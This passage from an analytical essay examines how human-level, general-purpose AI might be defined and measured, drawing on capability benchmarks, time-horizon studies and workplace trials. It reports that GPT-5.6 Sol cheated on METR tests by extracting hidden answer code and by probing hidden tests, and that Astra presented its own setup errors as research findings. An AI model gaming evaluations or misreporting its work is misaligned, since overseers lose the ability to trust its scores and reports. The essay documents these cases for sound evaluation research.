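The company uses the typical adult as its standard, which makes little sense for skilled work. A typical adult looking at a chest X-ray can only guess, so a program that guesses would count as human-level. A trained radiologist is a more useful comparison, and the best radiologist in the country is a much harder one. "Levels of AGI" compares systems only with people who have the relevant skill. That solves the X-ray problem, but a system that must match a radiologist at reading X-rays, a translator at Portuguese and a plumber at fixing pipes is held to a standard that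 no single person meets.

A reasonable standard for this milestone is the performance of an ordinary adult on tasks that nearly everyone does, such as following a conversation or carrying a full cup, and of an ordinary trained worker on tasks that take training. No individual could meet this standard on every task, so a system that did would already have a wider range of skills than any living person.

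Yampolskiy's main argument is about which tasks to choose. He says people are not general intelligences, because machines can learn things that no person can. For example, by 2020 narrow programs could recover passwords from the sound of typing and estimate from a photograph of the retina whether someone smoked. He defines an AGI as a system that can learn anything any agent can learn, so AGI is the same as superintelligence and human-level AI is only a part of it. He adds that an agent combining the narrow programs of 2020 would have beaten any individual on average across all possible problems.

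Almost all possible problems are ones nobody has ever needed to solve, so a system's average performance across all possible problems is a poor guide to whether it can cook dinner. General-purpose multimodal AI covers the tasks people do and corresponds to what Yampolskiy calls human-level AI.

### The case that human-level AI is already here

Four researchers at the University of California San Diego think that machines have reached human-level intelligence. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment published in *Nature* in February, starts from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. The researchers then remove conditions they consider unfair. A machine need not be perfect or expert in every field, they argue, because no person is, and it need not work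 like a brain.

According to an account by Erika Johnson of the same university, they sorted the evidence into three tiers:

- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a March 2025 experiment, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual people.
- The expert tier requires gold-medal results at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
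- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make.

Chen and colleagues concluded that the leading language models had met the first two tiers. They said we should credit the models with general intelligence because we credit other people with it on much weaker evidence.

Several critics replied that good answers are the wrong kind of evidence. In the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin pointed out that a large enough look-up table could answer any typed question, though nobody would call the table intelligent. He compared the problem to judging whether an apple in a grocery grew on a tree, where a glance is enough unless you know that many people have been working hard on convincing fakes. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argued that engineers know language models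 work by statistically predicting the next token, and that this explains the models' behaviour without any appeal to intelligence. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traced the comment's conclusion to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of.

These objections do not affect this milestone, even if they are right about intelligence. A look-up table would pass if it translated contracts and diagnosed engine faults as well as trained people do. The mechanism matters only because it helps predict how a system will do on untested tasks.

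Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus have a stronger case here in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, because they doubt the performance itself. In a comparison they describe, people and language models judged the reliability of news outlets under the same conditions. Their verdicts often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident answers. A model can therefore match people on ordinary cases and still do worse on difficult ones.

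A later result has undermined another part of their reply, which described AI proofs of open problems as fast recombination of known techniques, partly on problems that had stayed open because few people cared about them. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model had helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart. The question is not obscure, and the best bound had been 246 for more than a decade until the mathematician Julia Stadlmann lowered it to 240.

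The philosopher Daniel Story, also on Daily Nous, raised the most relevant objection for this milestone. Chen and colleagues dismiss the demand for a body as human-centred bias. They point out that people would call an alien intelligent if it spoke to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not reduce his intelligence. Story noticed that their own definition is human-centred, since it refers to the tasks humans can do, and that controlling a body is one of them. *Turing cycles* (2026) makes a similar objection, that the comment shifts from general intelligence to "AGI". This milestone counts tasks, and Hawking's illness prevented him from doing many of them even though it left his intelligence intact.

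Will Conner, another commenter, thought the comment dealt with autonomy too quickly. Chen and colleagues compare today's models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. Answering when asked is enough for general-purpose multimodal AI, because a person sets the tasks. Their claim comes closest to this milestone with its movement requirement left out.

### Ten abilities and one score

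Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to settle such arguments by measurement. *A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its mental abilities. The paper has more than thirty authors, including Marcus and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies nearly all major intelligence tests. For about a century, psychologists have given people many tests and used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find which scores rise and fall together. Someone who does well on one test of short-term memory usually does well on others, so psychologists treat those tests as measures of one broad ability. The theory has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities in the middle and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom.

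Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten domains, gave each 10% of the total, and adapted tests for humans to machines.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
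| On-the-spot reasoning | work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | hold a list of numbers in mind and reverse it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | recall an address from earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list many uses for a pencil, without inventing facts when asked about history | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
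| Auditory processing | tell whether two made-up words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | react, read and calculate quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each domain score is the sum of the points earned on its parts. Speed has ten parts worth 1% each, and GPT-5 earned the points for reading, writing and arithmetic but none for the other seven. In memory retrieval, it earned 4 of the 6 points for producing ideas fluently and none of the 4 for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

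Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks but don't fix a set of questions, so anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train for the test, but two honest graders may give different scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* counts it as a strength that the definition rests on an existing theory of human abilities, which its proponents cannot rewrite to suit themselves. It adds that they still choose the weights, the conditions for testing memory and the rule for combining scores.

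The "well-educated adult" in this definition is better educated than the phrase suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents someone who has mastered all the tested areas, not just someone with a degree. One sample question is to find the value of k that makes the integral of kxe^(−2x) from zero to infinity equal 1. Many university graduates could not find the answer, which is 4.

The ten domains include sight and hearing but not movement. An appendix to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad human abilities from an earlier version of the theory, including touch, smell, physical coordination and the sense of one's own body position. It notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities. They did so because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and motors.

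The robot tests make this separation hard to maintain. In RoboDojo's mahjong task, GPT-6 Astra always failed, while the best trained policy usually succeeded with the same simulated arms. Better motors would not explain that difference, although the two used different controls. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory of human abilities but gives half the total score to sensing and movement and the other half to the average of four cognitive domains. A system with perfect cognitive scores and no ability to move would get 50% on this measure but could get 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure.

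### Why averages are misleading

An average score can hide a missing ability. If human level counts as 100, a system that is at human level in nine abilities out of ten and cannot do the tenth at all averages 90. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an AI with a total of 90% but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the full profile along with the total.

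There are three obvious ways to combine n scores s₁, …, sₙ:

- mean = (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n
- geometric mean = (s₁ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)
- minimum = the lowest score

With the mean, each point gained on one ability offsets a point lost on another. The geometric mean multiplies the scores, so a single zero makes the result zero. The minimum depends only on the weakest ability.

| Scores in ten abilities | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
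|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 100, one at 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine at 100, one at 10 | 91 | 79 | 10 |
| Nine at 100, one at 50 | 95 | 93 | 50 |
| All ten at 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| GPT-5 | 57 | 0 | 0 |

The geometric mean falls to zero if any ability is missing, but one poor ability lowers it only slightly. A system that is half as good as a person at hearing, and as good at everything else, still scores 93. The geometric mean is also very sensitive to changes near zero. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 30 and nothing else changed, its arithmetic mean would rise only from 57 to 60, while its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54.

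Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed a compromise that uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary mean, 0 gives the geometric mean, and −1 gives the harmonic mean, which weak scores lower even more. He averages the results over the whole range from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7% and GPT-5 a score of 24%.

The formulas break down at zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. The exact figures need some caution because they depend on which number he picks. He reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, but the formula yields about 10% with the paper's value of one millionth on a scale of 0 to 100. Getting 16% requires a value of about 0.0001.

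He also argues that 24% is more realistic than 58%, the mean of the GPT-5 scores he used, because versions of GPT-5 scored only 10% to 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning puzzles. This is weak evidence, since the puzzles test one kind of reasoning and Astra now scores 95% on them.

Of these measures, only the minimum fits the words "each task", but no one would pass if it were applied literally. GPT-5 scores zero in one of ten domains, but seven of the ten contain at least one narrower ability on which it scores zero. Dividing the tasks finely enough would produce zeros for people too, such as those who cannot whistle. The lowest of hundreds of scores can also depend on bad luck in a single test.

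A workable rule is that a system meets the milestone when its weakest broad area of ability is near human level, even if it has a few odd failures within each area. These areas could include sight, hearing, movement, language and memory.

### What the 2026 tests show

François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, argued in 2019 that a benchmark score measures skill, and that developers can give a system skill by training it on enough data. He therefore tested systems on puzzles they had not seen before. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recalls his argument in criticising how AI researchers discuss general intelligence.

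ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with people. At launch, every leading model scored below 1%, according to Research & Development World. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

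The difference comes from the harness, the software that sends the game to the model and returns its moves. In the standard harness, used for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The second harness kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations to make them fit. With the second harness, Astra scored 96.7% even when the testers turned its reasoning effort off.

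Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledged that the outlet's own coverage had made this comparison. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%.

The 99.9% figure is arguably better for comparison with people, because a human player does not forget every unwritten thought between moves. ARC Prize is stricter and expects a future AGI to solve the games in the standard harness too.

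The comparison also depends on which humans are used. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among only those who completed it. Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels in the more favourable harness. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. If the scored games are about as hard as the public ones, even Astra's lower result is better than the average tester's.

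*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%, again with the special harness. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) says it was the first model to do so, but also notes that users were reporting failures. When ARC Prize published the first Astra results, it said it was not calling the model AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real life often lacks.

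Astra's other results vary widely:

| Test | What it covers | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | finding items on a computer screen | 92.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | operating a computer, with partial credit | 72.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | very hard academic questions, with tools | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | professional work | 41.4% |

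OpenAI gives no human scores beside the results in this table, so the table alone doesn't show how close Astra is to human level. Very few people could answer even one FrontierMath Tier 4 problem, so Astra's 97.6% is far above what an ordinary trained worker would score. On AutomationBench, where Astra scored 41.4%, a competent employee might score twice as much or only slightly more. The benchmark can still show progress, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1%.

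### The jagged profile

Researchers call a system's performance jagged when it is far above human level on some tasks and far below it on others. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) predicts that AI will stay jagged, combining superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, even within one field. If so, no single number can measure how intelligent a system is.

Yampolskiy quotes Hans Moravec, who pictured human abilities as a landscape and computing power as water rising over it. Arithmetic and rote memory lie in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Astra's results fit this picture well, since it is close to human level in research mathematics but still well below it in controlling a simulated robot arm.

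Models probably do better on some tasks than others for two reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that models do best where training data is abundant, as in general knowledge, reading and mathematics. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus suspects that recent models do best where a computer can check the answer. That would help explain why models have improved so fast at proofs. A developer can let a model attempt millions of problems and reward the correct solutions, but has no comparable way to check whether a letter is tactful.

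Human abilities are uneven too. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* points out that they look even only because we use ourselves as the standard. Measured against a machine, a person would seem strangely bad at multiplication and unusually good at tying shoelaces.

A system reaches this milestone only when its weakest area reaches human level. Because the profile of abilities is jagged, its strongest areas will be far beyond human level by then. The first general-purpose multimodal AI will therefore be superhuman at many tasks. An AI with average human ability at every task will probably never exist, unless someone builds one on purpose.

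### How a score can be wrong

A score overstates a system's ability when the system has already seen the questions or similar ones. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found evidence of such contamination across widely used tests and noted that leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years. About six months after the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark was released, a model scored 99.9% on it.

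OpenAI's security tests show how large the effect may be. On ExploitBench, which requires a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that models might have seen these older flaws in training, so it built a new version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on it, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Some of the drop may be because the new problems are harder, but Astra's 100% on the original version clearly did not mean that it could exploit any flaw.

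Systems can also pass a test for the wrong reason. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite medical tests in which models stayed accurate even when key information was missing. A model that diagnoses correctly without that information must be using some other clue, and a hospital cannot count on that clue being there. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording the questions or asking similar new ones to check whether the score holds.

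"A Definition of AGI" describes a subtler problem, "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a model that cannot form lasting memories can reread the whole transcript before each answer. This works for an afternoon's conversation, but it becomes slow and expensive as the transcript grows, and it fails for jobs that build on weeks of experience.

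Scores published by companies can also overstate the performance a user gets. OpenAI, for example, reports each model's best score at any effort setting. In the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort and 17.5% at low effort.

Scores can also be too low. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The score rose to 38.3% when OpenAI turned on two settings that its ordinary products already use, which keep earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. The model was the same, so the first score mostly measured how badly it played without these settings. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks an ability until testers have tried to bring it out, while a high score on new questions is stronger evidence that it has the ability.

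### How close are today's systems?

Today's best models perform at least as well as an ordinary trained worker on most language, knowledge and mathematics tasks, and better on many. They now solve unfamiliar puzzles at least as well as the general public. In an earlier assessment by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 points for on-the-spot reasoning, the category that included Chollet's puzzles.

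Sight is harder to judge. GPT-5 earned only 4 points out of 10, with none for visual reasoning. Astra reads screens well, and it scores 0.84 for transcribing printed string quartets, against 0.19 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both tests are narrow, and neither involves watching a busy street. OpenAI's table contains no hearing test. The AGI Society found a similar gap when it compared Astra with earlier proposals for testing AGI, because nobody had tried the model on several of them.

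Whether a system is near human level on memory depends on what the grader accepts. When Astra writes software, it can keep notes as a session grows and search the earlier parts. Hendrycks and colleagues might call this another contortion, because nothing in the network changes. But people also keep diaries and look things up. If the system can recall an address it was given yesterday and apply last week's correction without a reminder, it should get credit for the task under this milestone. Notes may not be enough for a skill that improves with practice, such as playing the piano.

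Movement is the clearest failure, with Astra succeeding only about 22% of the time in RoboDojo. General-purpose multimodal AI therefore does not exist yet. A version without a body may be close, or may already exist if the definition requires "almost all" tasks rather than "each" task.

A generous grader could give Astra 100 in each of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains, then add movement as an eleventh and give it 22. The mean would be 93 and the minimum 22. But the 22 is a success rate, not a percentage of human performance, since a person steering the same simulated arms would sometimes drop things too. Testers would have to put people at the same controls to find out how far below human level Astra is.

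## Why is doing each task well not the same as doing a job unaided?

With general-purpose multimodal AI, a person still sets each task and checks the result. Without that person, one mistake can spoil all the work that follows. Suppose a job has 100 steps, each step depends on the one before, and a system gets each step right 99% of the time. If nobody catches the errors, the chance of finishing the job correctly is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

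The result changes a great deal if the system can catch its own errors. Let e be the chance of an error at each step, c the share of errors that the system notices and repairs, and n the number of steps. Then:

chance of success = (1 − e × (1 − c))ⁿ

| Error rate per step | Share of errors repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 90% | 90% | 37% |
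| 0.1% | none | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 99% | 90% |

Fixing nine out of ten errors helps exactly as much as making a tenth as many. People depend on fixing their errors at work. For example, a grocer who orders 200 loaves instead of 20 will notice the mistake by the time the van arrives.

According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI, for example, withdrew three mathematical manuscripts in October, the day after releasing a large batch of AI results, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it.

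The 37% figure is too pessimistic for most jobs, because their steps are only loosely connected. For example, a wrong price on the jam does not affect next week's staff rota. Researchers therefore need to measure how quickly success falls as work gets longer.

### Measuring tasks by the time they take people

The steps in a job are hard to count because nobody agrees on what a step is. In 2023 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed measuring time instead. He defined a "t-AGI" as a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-second AGI would have to recognise objects at a glance, a one-hour AGI would have to sit exams and diagnose patients, and a one-month AGI would have to carry out plans such as founding a company. Ngo thought the systems of 2023 had reached one second and were approaching one minute.

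Nobody has measured t-AGI directly, because it covers most cognitive tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, uses a narrower measure called the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced this measure and defines it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation works out a horizon:

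1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of those who succeed.
2. The AI model attempts each task six times, with tools and a limit on how much text it can produce. Automatic checks and human reviewers look for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

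The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length. If p is the chance of success, t the task length, h the 50% horizon and b a number that sets how steep the curve is, then:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^b

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A task also counts as long only if its steps build on one another. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

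### Does the chance of failure stay the same?

METR's first results suggested a simple rule to the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then falls in the same way as the amount of a radioactive substance:

success over time t = 0.5^(t/h)

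An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would complete half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. This rule is a continuous version of the chain of steps, with every minute as a step. Under it, the 80% horizon must be 0.32 times the 50% horizon.

Figures for GPT-6 Astra do not fit a constant failure rate. In September, Huxiu reported that Astra's time horizon drops from 12 hours at 50% reliability to 70 minutes at 80%. A constant failure rate would give about 3.9 hours at 80%, more than three times as long.

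The press figures are unconfirmed, and there is reason to doubt them. Huxiu does not attribute them to METR and published them a week after the model's release, while METR typically needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation. They are also close to METR's February estimates for a much older model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which were 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes. Horizons had been growing exponentially, so a September model should have had much longer ones.

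However, the shortfall does not depend on Huxiu's figures. For Opus 4.6, a constant failure rate would predict a time horizon of about 4 hours 40 minutes at 80% success, but METR's estimate was less than a quarter of that.

Ord has since changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who tried a slightly more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. It adds one number, K, to the formula:

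success over time t = 0.5^((t/h)^K)

If K is 1, the failure rate is constant. If K is below 1, an agent is most likely to fail early, and the risk per minute falls as the task goes on. The two Huxiu figures imply a K of about 0.5. This table shows how much the change matters for a model with a horizon of 12 hours:

| Length of task for a person | Success if the failure rate is constant | Success if K = 0.5 |
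|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 92% |
| 70 minutes | 93% | 81% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 10% | 28% |

The agent does better on week-long tasks than the simple rule predicts, and worse on short ones. The short ones may matter more to an employer, because a worker who fails one ten-minute task in twelve needs constant checking.

There are at least two possible reasons for the pattern. An agent might become less likely to fail as it goes, since one that has worked sensibly for an hour has probably understood the task. The other possibility is that the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 2 hours on half the tasks and 50 hours on the rest. Its failure rate is constant on each kind, but its overall failure rate falls over time because it fails most of the hard tasks early, and those it is still working on are mostly easy. Across both kinds, its 50% horizon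 is about 7 hours and its 80% horizon is only 1 hour 23 minutes, instead of the 2 hours 15 minutes that the simple rule predicts.

Unequal difficulty is certainly part of the explanation. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again after a failure, as the chain of steps suggests an agent should, would not have helped with the third that always failed.

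A manager who knows which tasks an agent can do will use it as a tool for only those tasks and get far better than 50% reliability. An agent doing the job unaided, as a worker would, has to handle every task that comes up.

### Why a 12-hour horizon is not a working day

People have widely shared screenshots of METR's chart, often suggesting that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises this use of the chart. METR also warns against reading it this way, for reasons directly relevant to this milestone.

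The people whose times METR uses have little background knowledge of the task. They are like a new hire or a freelancer on the first day, and an experienced employee who knows the project would be much faster. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and work that no program can grade. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole.

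The tasks also cover only a few fields. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model with a 12-hour horizon in software might have a horizon of only a few minutes in another field. Such a model would not be a 12-hour AGI in Ngo's sense.

Task horizons are also becoming harder to measure. Since May, METR has described any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the result depended heavily on how the testers treated cheating. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in others it put code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In November, the title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues'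 (2026) *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* also said that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Reliability of 99% would be closer to what many employers want, but METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks. With Huxiu's two figures, Ord's original rule gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes while METR's logistic curve gives about 19 seconds, and neither estimate deserves much trust.

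### What else a worker needs

An employee who could do every task in the job description might still be very bad at the job. Some of the abilities such an employee lacks hardly show up in tests that last an afternoon.

People get better at their jobs by doing them. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so a correction made one day has no effect the next unless something records it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared this in 2025 to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. As soon as one makes a mistake, the teacher sends that student away and writes instructions for the next. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the instructions are. Similarly, an agent that does not learn remains like METR's freelancer on the first day, however long it has been in the job.

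The games of ARC-AGI-3 show how much a model can learn within a task. While playing, Astra made up its own notation for the state of each game and used it to plan moves. But Huxiu points out that Astra did not keep the notation afterwards or build on it in later tasks. A person who had invented a good notation would use it again the next day.

Developers are closing part of this gap with better records, such as the searchable notes that Astra keeps when it writes software. According to OpenAI, earlier models summarised a long session whenever it outgrew the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and each summary could lose details, such as why an attempted repair had failed. Models have also become better at using long texts. When OpenAI tested whether they could find the right passage among eight similar ones in up to a million tokens, Astra scored 96.3% and Sol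 73.8%. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading, which is enough for a busy week's documents. However, a model that can find last week's mistake in a file has not necessarily learned to avoid repeating it.

Choosing goals is harder to test, since a test normally supplies one. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers complained about their agents' judgement in research. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the interviews covered. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would stay ahead in ideas. The researchers work for the company that sells the agent, but their account is more believable because it includes complaints as well as praise.

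Agents still often miss their own errors. The research group Epoch AI asked Astra to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Astra set the limit on the models' output too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. The wrong setting was an ordinary slip, but the serious failure was that Astra did not suspect its own set-up when so many runs came back empty. This corresponds to a low value of c in the table at the start of this section.

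There has been some progress here too. On OpenAI's internal hallucination test, Astra scored 4.2% and Sol 12.2% (lower is better). But an agent that rarely invents facts can still misjudge its own work.

Employers also give vague instructions. Huxiu describes a comparison that OpenAI published, in which a user asked for a job-hunting website for someone changing careers. The previous model worked silently for 13 minutes 15 seconds and delivered a finished site. Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into. OpenAI says Astra can also ask such questions while continuing with the parts that do not depend on the answer. It also says earlier models sometimes treated a mid-task correction as an entirely new goal.

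A system should count as working unaided if it needs no more help than a competent person would need in the same job. Astra's question about the industry would be acceptable under this standard, because only the user knows the answer and a good human employee would ask too. The playlist transfer would fail, since Halperin had to supervise it for three hours.

### Early proposals for a job test

Several people have proposed testing machines on whole jobs instead of a list of abilities. Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer at Stanford University, suggested in 2005 replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". Machines would take the tests that qualify people for ordinary occupations, and the share of jobs they could do acceptably would measure progress toward human-level AI. He wanted researchers to build one system that people could teach any of those jobs, instead of a special machine for each.

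Nilsson's test gives a fraction, so it can measure partial success. One weakness has become clearer since, because AI models do far better in qualifying exams than at the work the exams are supposed to predict. Passing the bar exam is better evidence of readiness for legal work in a human graduate than in an AI model, because the graduate has also had to turn up on time, keep secrets and deal with people for twenty-odd years.

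Suleyman used the phrase "artificial capable intelligence" for systems that can achieve complex goals with little oversight, a stage he placed before full AGI. In his million-dollar test, an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1,000,000 within months by researching and designing a product, finding a manufacturer, negotiating contracts and running the marketing. A person could still open the bank account and sign documents. The test describes unaided work well, but hardly anyone could pass it, so an AI could fail and still be as capable as most shopkeepers.

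The ten tasks that Marcus and Brundage drew up in 2024 for a bet on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027 have a similar problem. Most end in a single product that a judge can inspect, such as a legal brief without invented cases or a summary of a new film. Only three explicitly require little or no human involvement: writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. The list therefore tests autonomy only at a level that almost no human reaches. No task involves ordinary work over several months, which would show whether a system could hold down a job.

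### What happened in real work

Running a shop is closer to ordinary work. Before Andon Market opened, an AI agent ran a small shop inside Anthropic's office. Toner recounts in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that the agent sometimes made up the address of its payment account, so it could not receive the money. When employees asked for tungsten cubes, it began selling metal objects without checking what they cost, and lost money on them. It also once told a customer it would be waiting beside the shop in a navy blazer and a red tie.

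The later agent, Luna, ran a whole shop with employees, far beyond anything attempted in the office shop. Many of its failures, such as the late rent, are ones a poor human manager also makes. That looks like real progress, but the comparison is weak because the two shops were in different places and run by different models. Neither trial had a control, such as a human manager with the same lease and budget.

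Epoch AI ran a more careful test using its own work. In February 2026 the researcher Anson Ho tried to get AI to do parts of his job, and it failed every task. By October the group had turned this into a regular evaluation with five kinds of task that its staff do, including graphic design and planning research. The models have to gather context and use tools, and Epoch grades the results by the criteria it would apply to an employee. A score of 100% means Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI.

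GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led in October, both averaging 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean the models were 65% of the way to automation, since models may meet the easier criteria first. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic from many examples of Epoch's style, it produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer produced a simple one. Epoch would have rejected or revised each of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it.

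Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a poor sign for plans to have models check their own work.

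As with single tasks, the result depends on whom the models are compared with. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Epoch's staff are specialists at a research group, so their standard is stricter than "about as well as a person", and a contractor may be closer to the ordinary trained worker. Epoch had also dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the group now partly automates that step. An average over the remaining tasks therefore leaves out the clearest success.

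The Remote Labor Index, an earlier test mentioned in a reader's comment under the October article, showed the same pattern of failure. AI agents attempted 240 real freelance projects, and the best agent completed 2.5% of them to an acceptable standard. The models tested, which included GPT-5, are now far out of date, but the reasons for failure are still informative. Poor-quality work accounted for 45.6% of the failures, and incomplete or unusable files accounted for 35.7%.

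OpenAI has the largest set of results from everyday use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much of the company's own research its agents can do. The company estimated how often agents finished a delegated task without anyone stepping in:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
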